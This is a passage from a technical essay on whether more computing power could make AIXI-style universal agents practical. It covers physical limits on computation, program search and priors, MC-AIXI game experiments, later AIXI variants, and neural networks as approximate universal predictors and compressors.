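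Hutter's 2002 algorithm shows the same trade more clearly. It solves any precisely specified problem by spending 10% of its time enumerating proofs that some program is correct and runs within a stated time, 10% calculating those time limits, and 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. For large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, provided that the time limit is easy to calculate. This removes Levin's factor of 2^l from the running time but adds a fixed amount of time that doubles with each extra bit in the length of the proof. Hutter called his bounds on the constants "tremendous".

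AIXItl's guarantee also applies only to programs that can justify their actions. Hutter acknowledged that a program might find good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them with a high estimate of future reward. Other programs may never overestimate their future reward, but the proof of this may not exist or may be longer than the limit l_P. AIXItl would select a bad driver with a provable estimate over a neural network that drives better without one. Hutter doubted that a program could make good decisions without any justification, but he accepted that the justification might not translate into a provable estimate of reward.

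Switching between programs also causes problems. One program may lead the agent into a situation that only that program can handle, and AIXItl may then follow a different one. Hutter compared this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. He expected little trouble when a task consists of separate episodes, as when one player replaces another between games.

### How much computation physics allows

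Each bit added to the program length limit l doubles the work per cycle, so running at the same speed takes twice the hardware. The physical limits on computing therefore imply a maximum value for l.

Energy limits how fast a physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd used this limit to calculate that one kilogram of matter, with all its mass converted into usable energy (E = mc²), could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged. The one-kilogram computer would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and removing its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd estimated that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per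 second.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* uses the same principle to estimate that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations, or 2^399, since the Big Bang. Even if testing a program took a single operation, an exhaustive search using all of those operations would only reach programs of about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, roughly the length of a short English sentence.

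The next table gives the same calculation for smaller computers. The figures in its last column apply if the right program must run for 10^20 steps, the number Schmidhuber used in a similar calculation. The data centre row is based on an estimate, explained below, of the best possible conventional chip.

| Computer | Operations | Longest program, one step each | Longest program, 10^20 steps each |
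|---|---|---|---|
| All computers built up to about 2001 | 2 × 10^31 | 104 bits | 38 bits |
| One-gigawatt data centre at the limit for conventional chips, for a year | 1.5 × 10^32 | 107 bits | 40 bits |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, for a year | 3 × 10^47 | 158 bits | 91 bits |
| One kilogram of matter at Lloyd's limit, for a year | 1.7 × 10^58 | 193 bits | 127 bits |
| The observable universe, since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 399 bits | 332 bits |

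A quantum computer could search longer programs using Grover's algorithm, which needs only about the square root of the usual number of tests. The 10^120 operations available over the universe's history would then be enough for programs of up to about 800 bits. AIXItl's setup lowers the limit. If all 10^120 operations went into checking proofs, the longest proofs would have about 380 bits, and each must include a description of the program it is about.

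The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A computer that used the Sun's full power and erased one bit per step could therefore perform about 4 × 10^54 steps in a year, enough for a search of about 182 bits.

Real chips are much less efficient. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far CMOS, the standard chip technology, can improve. They started from Landauer's limit and added the extra energy needed for reliable switching and for charging the wires between transistors. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the chips of 2023. That is less than eight doublings, so the same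 energy would extend the search to programs less than one byte longer. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it has for graphics processors, chips would reach that estimated limit in about 20 years.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a computer can avoid Landauer's limit by using only reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. Program search suits this method well because, as Schmidhuber observed, the search undoes every change a tested program has made before trying the next one. Reversible chips would require a different kind of circuit, and Ho and colleagues left them out of their estimate. Such chips would still be subject to Lloyd's limits, which concern speed rather than heat.

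### A 1,000-bit search and the 2012 exchange

A machine that can test only one program would need its capacity doubled 1,000 times to search through all programs of 1,000 bits. By Lloyd's deliberately high estimate, all the computers ever built had performed enough operations by about 2001 to cover 104 of these doublings. At one doubling every two years, the other 896 would take almost 1,800 years. But after only 295 more doublings, or 590 years, the total would reach the universe's 10^120 operations, and the search would still be short by a factor of about 10^181.

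Waiting for the universe to age helps very little. In Lloyd's model, the number of possible operations increases with the square of the universe's age, so each additional bit requires a universe about 41% older. A 1,000-bit search would become possible at an age of roughly 10^100 years. This estimate is optimistic because the model assumes that matter dominates the expansion of the universe, but dark energy now does.

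These figures settle most of the 2012 disagreement about AIXItl. Its defender was right that growth without limit would eventually exceed any fixed compute requirement, but physics limits growth, and the critic was right to doubt that the visible universe could run a reasonable AIXI-like algorithm. There will never be enough compute to search exhaustively over programs of more than a few hundred bits. AIXItl therefore can't support a prediction that AGI is "just a matter of time" unless an intelligent program, together with the proof about it, is extraordinarily short.

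Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about his own search method. He calculated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the physical limit, might find an additional 200-bit program within a minute, if the program ran for 10^20 steps. The same computer would need about 3 × 10^21 years to find a 300-bit program.

### The length of a learning program

A defender of AIXItl can reply that the search only has to find a program that learns, not a finished mind, since AIXItl gives every program the full history of percepts. The learning program can be far shorter. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million adjustable numbers, which take up about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* describes a program of about 3,000 bytes, or 24,000 bits, that runs the trained model.

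That program does not learn, but a complete program that learns can also be short. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains and runs a small model of the same kind in 200 lines of Python, with no additional software libraries. Karpathy writes that the file contains all the necessary algorithms and that "Everything else is just efficiency."

Searching for the learner instead of the mind takes far less computation, but still far more than the universe could supply. 3,000 bytes are 24,000 bits, and 2^24,000 is a number with more than 7,000 digits. A programming language designed for people is not the most compact way to write a program, so suppose that better encoding makes the code ten times shorter. The remaining 2,400 bits would still exceed the universe's 399 by about 2,000, and each extra bit doubles the search.

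Neither program is AGI, and nobody knows the length of the shortest program that would become AGI. It could be shorter than these examples, because people wrote them to be readable or to run fast, and AIXItl could use a slow program if t were large enough. It could also be much longer. Hutter raised the possibility that human genes contain information that guides reasoning, which evolution used a huge amount of computation to produce. In that case, he wrote, intelligence could be complicated, and a simple formal definition could not lead to an efficient algorithm. One could copy the information from genes or brains, but then the most important part would come from outside the theory.

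Program length depends on the choice of machine, so one can invent a language in which a single instruction means "run this particular learner", and the learner is then only a few bits long. But somebody must already have the learner to write that language. Somebody must also already have it to include its code in AIXItl's first percept, which would let a very short program run that code. Hutter admitted that it would be "cheating" to claim in such a case that nobody had built special-purpose algorithms into the system.

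### Cheaper ways to search

The factor 2^l is an upper bound for any target program, and a particular search can be much easier because many different programs may work equally well. If about a million of the 2^1,000 programs of 1,000 bits worked, a search that draws programs at random would need about 2^980 attempts instead of 2^1,000, since a million is about 2^20. To bring the search within 2^399 attempts, about 2^601 of the programs would have to work. This is possible in principle, since a program can contain many irrelevant bits, but it would mean that the essential part is only 399 bits long.

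AIXItl benefits less from such luck, because its setup checks every string of l_P bits whether the problem is hard or easy. Hutter suggested searching for proofs more cleverly, for example with advanced theorem provers or genetic algorithms, which improve candidates by mutation and selection. He then remarked that "We seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level," though he still considered it progress to have reduced AI to a question of computation. Relying on a clever proof search weakens the hardware argument, however, because such a search is the kind of software that faster computers were supposed to make unnecessary.

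The most effective remedy is a better prior, meaning a better initial judgement of which programs are likely to work. Universal search can use a prior that isn't based on program length. If it gives a program p a share P(p) of the time, it needs at most on the order of t/P(p) steps to solve a problem that p solves in t steps, according to *The New AI*. On a log scale, finding p therefore adds −log2 P(p) bits to the log2 t bits for running it. The usual prior sets P(p) to 2^(−l), so finding p adds l bits, as before. But if a better prior gives a 24,000-bit program one chance in a trillion, finding it adds only about 40 bits.

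Schmidhuber tested this with a system called OOPS, which uses solutions to earlier problems to change the probabilities of later programs. The main task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Thirty disks require more than a billion moves, but a short program that calls itself can produce them all. OOPS built programs from 73 instructions, including a few Schmidhuber added for the puzzle. Without training on easier tasks, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week on a personal computer.

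Schmidhuber then had OOPS start with a simpler problem, printing any given number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It found a general solution in about 0.3 days. Like a solution to the Hanoi puzzle, this one had to call itself, and OOPS used it to raise the probabilities of the instructions involved. Within about three more days, OOPS found a program that solves the Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

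Before this training, the essential Hanoi code had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14, equivalent to a code length of about 44 bits. The complete program that OOPS found afterwards had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11, or about 33 bits. Schmidhuber put the gain at a factor of about 1,000 and estimated that the search would have taken several years without the training. He also calculated that if the designer used hindsight to allow only the seven instructions the solution needs, the code length would fall to about 20 bits and OOPS could solve the puzzle with ten disks in less than an hour.

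The experiment shows that experience can replace a good deal of computation, although the problem was small and the designer helped substantially. This approach has limits because probabilities add up to at most one, so no prior can give more than 2^40 programs a probability of 2^(−40) or higher. A prior that reduces the computation needed to find useful programs has to increase it for most others, and it can do this reliably only if it contains information about which programs are useful. That information comes from human designers, earlier solutions or, more recently, language models trained on human-written code.

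A better prior makes extra hardware valuable again, but it is an improvement in software, so the claim that hardware alone would be enough is still false. A billionfold increase in computing power offsets only 30 bits of search. That makes no practical difference to a 24,000-bit search, but it shortens a 60-bit search from decades to about a second. In 2002 Schmidhuber expected computers to become about a billion times faster over the following thirty years. He calculated that OOPS could then learn to solve the 20-disk Hanoi puzzle in about a day, without training on the easier problem first and without raising the probabilities of the puzzle's special instructions.

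## Experiments with a Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI

No computer can search all programs of more than a few hundred bits, but an agent can apply the AIXI equation to a much smaller family of models. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2010) introduced the first practical agent of this kind, usually called MC-AIXI. It learned several simple games on a workstation, so its results show how extra computation affects an AIXI-like agent in practice.

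MC-AIXI has cheaper substitutes for AIXI's sum over all programs and for its look-ahead through every possible future.

### Context trees instead of all programs

MC-AIXI encodes its actions and percepts as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones. Its models are prediction suffix trees. Predicting with a tree means following its branches according to the previous bits, starting with the latest, until reaching a leaf that holds the probability that the next bit is 1. One tree might use only the last bit, while another also uses the bit before it whenever the last bit was 0. Each leaf's probability comes from counting the bits that have followed its context. After a zeros and b ones, the estimate for a 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), so three ones and one zero give 0.7.

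Nobody knows beforehand which tree suits a game, so MC-AIXI averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. It gives smaller trees more weight, much as Solomonoff induction favours short programs. There are 26 trees with a depth of at most three and 458,330 with a depth of at most five. For a maximum depth of 96, which Veness and colleagues used in several games, the number of trees has more than 10^28 digits.

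Context tree weighting, a data compression method from 1995, calculates this average exactly without listing the trees. It stores one tree of full depth with counts at every node, and works upwards from the leaves using the formula

P(node) = ½ · P(counts at this node) + ½ · P(left branch) · P(right branch)

The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that look at least one bit further back. The value at the root is the average over every tree. Each new bit changes the counts along only one path, so the work per bit grows with D, not with the number of trees.

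Suppose D is 1 and the history is 010101010. The first bit serves only as context, and after it every 0 follows a 1 and every 1 follows a 0. The tree that ignores context uses only the totals, four ones and four zeros, so it assigns equal probability to either bit coming next. The tree that uses the previous bit assigns the observed sequence 70 times as much probability, so it gets 70/71 of the weight. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the next bit being 1, and the weighted average of the two trees' predictions is 0.89.

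*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this family of models "massively reduced" compared with all computable distributions, though rich enough to compress data very well. Veness and colleagues proved that the predictions converge quickly if the environment's rules never change and depend only on a limited number of recent cycles. They also argued, without claiming full rigour, that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible if no mistake is irreversible, a condition that rules out the traps that make guarantees for AIXI difficult.

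### Sampled futures instead of a full look-ahead

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each step takes 26 bits to encode: two for the action, 16 for the observation and eight for the reward. A full look-ahead of four steps therefore has 2^104 branches, or about 2 × 10^31. Lloyd estimated that all computers ever built had performed roughly that many operations by 2001. Many of the possible bit patterns never occur in the game, but the model gives each some probability, so a full look-ahead would have to include them.

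MC-AIXI simulated 500 futures per move instead. It used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that was already successful in computer Go. Each simulation starts from the present and chooses actions by a score:

score = average reward so far (scaled to between 0 and 1) + C · √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of simulations that have reached this position, n is the number that then tried this action, and C sets how much the search explores. Suppose that, out of 100 simulations, 90 tried action A with an average of 0.6 and 10 tried action B with an average of 0.5. With C equal to 1, A scores 0.83 and B scores 1.18, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing poorly, its score soon drops and the search returns to A.

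After each simulated action, the context trees generate the next percept one random bit at a time. Once a simulation leaves the part of the search tree built so far, it picks actions at random up to the look-ahead limit. Its total reward is then included in the averages along its path. As the number of simulations grows, these averages converge to the values a full look-ahead would give.

One decision cycle has four steps.

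1. Simulate 500 futures. The agent updates its context trees with each simulated percept as if it were real, and undoes the changes after every simulation.
2. Perform the action with the highest average reward, or sometimes a random action.
3. Receive the real percept and update the context trees, one for each bit of the percept.
4. Return to step 1.

In Pac-Man, step 3 changes about 2,600 nodes in 24 trees, and this number stays the same however long the agent has been playing.

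The random actions in step 2 depart from AIXI, which explores whenever the expected benefit of the information outweighs the reward given up to get it. MC-AIXI can do this too, but only if the information is useful within its short look-ahead, so Veness and colleagues forced it to explore. In Pac-Man, almost all of its moves were random at first, but the share fell to about 37% after 100,000 cycles and below 1% after 500,000.

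### Results on eight small games

MC-AIXI had to learn every game from its own play, without being told the rules. Veness and colleagues used a machine with eight 2.53 GHz processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. The table lists what the agent needed for optimal or nearly optimal play.

| Game | Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | Find one of four cells with no useful observations | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
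| Cheese maze | Find the cheese, seeing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | Listen, then open the door without the tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4×4 grid | Reach a corner without seeing one's position | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
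| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent's habit | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | Play a three-card game against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

Tiger needed a lot of computation for each move. The agent gains 10 points for opening the right door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. Listening loses one point and reports the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, but opening one after two reports that agree gains about 6.7. The search has to look several moves ahead to find the plan of listening until the reports favor one side strongly enough, and it must sample the rare 100-point losses often enough to estimate their effect on the average score.

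Kuhn poker needed very little search but five million cycles of experience. Even perfect play against the agent's opponent earns an average of only 1/18 of a point per round, so the agent had to detect a tiny advantage despite the luck of the cards. At a tenth of a second per move, five million cycles take almost six days. A faster processor would shorten this, since the game runs on a computer, but the agent would still have to play as many rounds. In tic-tac-toe, the main difficulty was learning not to lose immediately by making an illegal move, according to *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010).

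Veness and colleagues found that MC-AIXI matched or beat two other general learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight games. U-Tree starts with a coarse description of the situation and refines it whenever a statistical test shows that a distinction affects future reward. It did well on most games, but the tests were so slow that it could complete only about 50,000 cycles in two days. Active-LZ predicts with a method borrowed from file compression. In an earlier comparison on rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI played optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ was still not playing optimally after 100 million. Active-LZ could not play tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. The team wrote its own versions of U-Tree and Active-LZ, which might have favoured MC-AIXI, but it tuned U-Tree separately for each game and checked that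 its Active-LZ reproduced published results.

Tree search contributed less to these results than one might expect. Veness and colleagues replaced it with a simpler planner that tries each first action and then continues at random. With the same number of simulations, it did as well or almost as well on six of the eight games. It was somewhat worse at rock-paper-scissors, and it failed at Extended Tiger, where its average reward was −0.97 instead of 3.97. The team argued that an accurate model mattered more than planning in such modest games. Most of the games also needed only about 1,000 simulations per move to play well, so a computer a million times faster would have improved the play very little.

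### Pac-Man

Pac-Man was much harder, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent moved through a 17×17 maze without a map. It could sense adjacent walls, see food or ghosts in a straight line, smell food within four squares, and tell whether a power pill was active. It lost one point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

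The average reward rose with the number of cycles played and the number of simulations per move. Veness and colleagues saw this as a reason for optimism about larger computers. Since nobody knows the best possible score for this version, the results don't show how close the agent came to it. Judging from recordings, the agent had learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts.

The agent had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are vulnerable. The published rewards include none for catching a ghost, so any benefit may have come later, from a safer maze, and a four-step look-ahead would usually miss it. The agent also moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view, probably because nothing within its four-step look-ahead made one direction better than the other.

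More computing power could extend the agent's look-ahead, but its memory was equally short. Its context trees covered only the last 96 bits, less than four cycles of Pac-Man, so the agent could not remember which parts of the maze it had already emptied, and no amount of search would have supplied this information.

### What a faster machine can and cannot improve

Extra simulations bring the agent closer to the best plan according to its model, but that plan can still be bad if the model is wrong. Veness and colleagues proved a bound on the prediction error that has two parts, the complexity of a tree and the mismatch between that tree and the true environment. If every tree in the family misses something important about the environment, the mismatch can grow with each cycle, and neither more data nor faster computation removes the error.

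A faster computer could use deeper trees, since the time an update takes grows only in proportion to the depth. But every leaf learns separately. A tree with a leaf for each combination of the last 30 bits has about a billion leaves, and visiting each one ten times takes at least ten billion interaction cycles.

For example, suppose pressing a button switches a hidden lamp on or off, and the agent sees the lamp once every 100 cycles. A short program can predict what the agent will see by storing one bit, the lamp's current state. A suffix tree must look back over all 100 cycles and have separate leaves for the 2^100 possible sequences of presses and pauses. AIXI would learn the rule quickly because the program is short, but an agent with suffix trees would almost never see the same sequence twice.

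Veness and colleagues acknowledged that a large tree would require "prohibitive amounts of experience" and that it was unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits. Changing one pixel that the tree includes sends the agent to a different leaf, although the picture looks the same to a person. Faster hardware can produce more experience when the environment is a computer program, as in all of these games, but a robot in a kitchen has to wait for real events.

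One could also use the extra computation for a richer family of models. The inventors of context tree weighting described three larger families, but their prediction time grows exponentially with the depth. Adding ever more programs eventually leads back to AIXItl, which is general but requires an infeasible amount of computation. MC-AIXI is feasible to run, but no machine, however fast, will make it general unless somebody also changes its models.

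### A planet's worth of computing power

A commenter on LessWrong took the opposite view, writing that anyone could download an inefficient but working subhuman AGI from GitHub, and that making it superhuman was "just a matter of adding an entire planet's worth of computing power". Someone who had implemented MC-AIXI replied that this probably underestimated the computation required, and described two weaknesses. The predictor prioritizes the most recent bits, so it barely connects events separated by a lot of noise. The search considers every action at least once, which works badly when there are very many.

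A planet-sized computer would help with the second weakness. A robot with 20 joints, each of which can move forward, move back or stay still, has about 3.5 billion possible actions per step, and a large enough computer could try them all. Such a computer would help much less with the first weakness. In Pac-Man, an event from 50 cycles ago lies 1,300 bits back, and a suffix tree can use it only by branching on everything that happened in between. The agent would run out of experience before it ran out of computing power, so the reply understated the problem by treating it as a need for more computation.

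The implementer called both weaknesses technical and thought that a better predictor might let MC-AIXI, running on an ordinary laptop, win at Robot Wars, a contest between fighting machines. Another participant doubted that replacing the predictor would be enough for anything so open-ended. Some in the thread thought that AIXI had reduced AGI to sequence prediction, where progress is easy to measure. A critic answered that the predictor would then have to do all the difficult thinking, including learning from books, so the problem was as hard as before. Hutter had said something similar about proof search in AIXItl. Both sides nevertheless expected any breakthrough to come from a better predictor, which is software, whereas the original claim was about adding hardware.

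### Later agents

Between 2012 and 2014, Veness and others extended the predictor to larger families of models. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng went further in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), letting the trees branch on logical statements about the whole history instead of on recent bits. A single statement can summarise a long stretch of experience, for example by giving the share of recent actions that were of a certain type. The statement "the number of presses is odd" would solve the lamp example at once, but someone has to think of including it.

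Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. At each step, it could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population or quarantine a chosen share. They supplied 1,489 candidate statements, and a selection procedure reduced these to a manageable set. The agent learned to end epidemics early, mostly by quarantine when vaccines were weak and mostly by vaccination when they were strong. It never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice is useless, partly because the statements didn't contain the necessary information. When they used a standard selection method instead, the agent's performance didn't improve with training and even declined, so whether it learned depended on which statements were selected. Twenty years after Hutter proposed the theory, they wrote that finding a good practical approximation of AIXI was still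 an open problem.

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) addressed the missing information by letting a human operator add new models while the agent runs. Earlier approximations used a fixed family of models. The new agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, gives more weight to models that predict rewards well, and it adapted quickly to useful new ones in several tests, including epidemic control. This is a sensible way to build a practical agent, but the added generality comes from the operator, not the computer.

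Other researchers have tried to avoid the computation that planning requires. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI replaces planning entirely with predictions of its own behaviour and of the environment. Kim and Lee (2026) introduced AIQI, which doesn't model the environment, in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, its behaviour eventually comes arbitrarily close to optimal, provided that its hypotheses include the true pattern of its own future rewards.

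Kim and Lee combined AIQI with context trees and compared it with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. AIQI did better on all three within the same limited running time because it chose each action without a tree search. It completed up to 100,000 cycles per run, against 10,000 for MC-AIXI. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee cut MC-AIXI's search on the grid to 40 simulations per move. They noted that MC-AIXI can play these games optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. In this small setting, computing power compensates for a less efficient algorithm, which fits the hardware argument. But both agents used context trees of the same depth, and MC-AIXI had already mastered these games in 2010.

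## Neural networks as approximations of universal prediction

MC-AIXI is fast because it averages over a small family of models, but this also keeps it from being general. Researchers can also approximate AIXI's predictions by training a neural network to imitate the results of a search for programs that explain the data. Large language models are also trained to predict, specifically the next piece of a text. If their training has the same effect, they may be the approximation of AIXI that faster computers made practical, and they could count as a success for the hardware argument.

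### How prediction training imitates Bayesian averaging

A network that predicts a sequence assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the log-loss. If the network gave probability p to the symbol that came next, the log-loss is −log2 p, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies in the data.

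Suppose the training data consist of many series of coin tosses. Half of the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half only 10%, and the data don't identify which kind of coin produced each series. Two heads begin 41% of the series and three heads begin 36.5%, so after two heads a third follows 89% of the time. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts heads with a probability of 0.89. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because two heads make the first kind of coin 81 times as likely as the second, and the average of 0.9 and 0.1 with those weights is 0.89. The network matches Bayes' rule without being programmed to use it, since any other prediction would give a higher average loss.

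*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), explains that the same holds for any mixture of data sources. The best possible network predicts like a Bayesian who knows the mixture but not which source produced the sequence. Reaching this optimum requires a network that can represent those predictions and a training method that finds them. The review calls such a network an "amortised" predictor because the computationally demanding inference happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes a single pass through the network. The parameters no longer change after training, but the network still adapts to a new sequence because it receives the earlier symbols as input.

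Researchers have checked this on sources simple enough for a computer to calculate the exact Bayesian prediction. Small networks trained on coin tosses matched that prediction, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails. Other networks learned to predict coins whose bias changed without warning. Over 256 tosses, their total loss differed from the exact algorithm's by about a hundredth of a bit.

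### Networks trained on random programs

To approximate Solomonoff induction, one replaces the coins with programs. If a universal machine reads random bits as its program, it runs each program with a probability equal to that program's weight in Solomonoff induction. Generating data this way is easy because the computer only has to run programs, whereas Solomonoff induction has to find every program that could have produced the data.

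Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks on the output of random programs. They used a language with seven instructions, stopped each program after 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. Most random programs produce dull output, so the team favoured certain combinations of instructions, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that the predictions remain universal after such a change, provided that every program still has some chance of appearing.

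The team compared five kinds of network, including transformers (the design behind today's language models) and LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time). They trained each kind in small, medium and large versions, and trained every version three times from different starting points. For comparison, they trained networks on two easier kinds of data.

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result |
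|---|---|---|
| Sequences from random context trees, the models used in MC-AIXI | Context tree weighting, which is exactly optimal here | The large transformer matched it and the large LSTM came close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string | The correct answers | The large transformer was clearly the best |
| Output of random programs | A loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction | All networks did better than the limit, and larger ones generally did best |

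Larger networks generally predicted better on all three kinds of data, which fits the contribution claim. The comparison with Solomonoff induction is weak, however, because nobody can calculate its actual loss, and a network can beat a loose bound on that loss and still be far from the ideal. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, so they had learned something reusable. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed even on context trees, where the exact method works at any length.

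Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, a total of 64 million, or about 2^26. A particular program that the sampler produces with probability 2^(−40) had about a 1 in 16,000 chance of appearing at all. A network may generalise to patterns it has never seen, but the proof that it approaches Solomonoff induction assumes an unlimited number of samples. Amortisation therefore does in advance only the part of the search that training covers, and a program with a long description is as hard to find by sampling as by universal search.

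Genewein and colleagues divide the prediction error into three parts. Some of it is randomness in the source, which no predictor can remove. Some comes from not knowing the source, which affects even Solomonoff induction. The rest is the gap between Solomonoff induction and the network, the only part that a larger network or longer training can reduce. More computation may not be enough to reduce even this part. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) presents a training objective that favours simple solutions. On an algorithmic task, the objective correctly favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods did not find it from a random start.

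### Language models as compressors

Prediction and compression are closely related because a program can store a symbol in about −log2 p bits if a predictor gave it probability p. A file's compressed size is therefore almost equal to the predictor's total log-loss on it. Researchers can use this relationship to test language models on data unrelated to language.

Delétang and colleagues ran such a test with models trained only on text, and Genewein and colleagues reprint the results. Each figure in the table is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for audio.

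| Compressor | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The small transformer compressed text well but more than doubled the size of images and audio. The largest model compressed images and audio better than the specialised formats did, although it had not trained on either. It must have learned to detect patterns that are not specific to text, as an approximation of universal prediction should.

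These figures leave out the size of the model, which anyone would need to decompress the files. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and the test files held one gigabyte each. With it included, the compressed text is 140 times as large as the original. The model saves about 0.4 gigabytes per gigabyte of text compared with gzip, so it would have to compress roughly 350 gigabytes of text to make up for its own size. Solomonoff induction gives long programs very little weight, so by that standard the model is a very poor explanation of a single file and makes sense only as an explanation of a very large body of data.

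Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for a model size at which better compression outweighs the size of the model itself. They trained transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these. Models with up to 20 million parameters beat standard compressors on a one-gigabyte file, even when the model's size was counted, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. Transfer to other kinds was generally weak. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data seems to appear somewhere between 20 million and a few billion parameters, though the larger models also trained on more varied data, so size may not be the only cause.

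### Moving planning into the predictor

AIXI has to plan as well as predict, and a network can also learn the results of planning. In an experiment described in the same review, Ruoss and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish 16 to evaluate the positions from 10 million games, then trained transformers to predict these evaluations. Most of the test positions were new to the networks. Without looking ahead, a network with 9 million parameters reached 2025 on the Elo scale for chess players, and one with 270 million reached 2299.

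The networks had learned much, but not all, of what Stockfish finds by searching. Stockfish was rated 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position, a lead over the networks that corresponds to winning about 97% of the points. Search also helped another program, Leela Chess Zero, whose network was rated 2418 alone and 2858 with 400 simulations per move. Computation during training can replace much of the computation during play, but for now the strongest programs use both.

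In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues applied a similar idea to AIXI. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's weighted average over environments and adds a weighted average over policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as predicted. It takes the action with the highest estimate, which is at least as good as what it predicted it would do. It then updates its predictions to reflect the improved behaviour and uses them to make its next choice. In small experiments with context trees, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

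Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, but the proof relies on an assumption about situations the agent rarely visits. They conjectured that this assumption is true but could not prove it. Kim and Lee call the proof's assumptions unjustified.

An agent that relies on predictions of its own behaviour could go wrong. For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.5 or enter a room with two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. It knows which button is better but predicts that it would press that one only 30% of the time, so it values the room at 0.3 and never enters. It would press the right button every time, but because it never enters, it never corrects its prediction. Kim and Lee fixed this by making the agent occasionally act at random. They proved that it then comes within a small margin of the best possible reward, as long as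 its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy.

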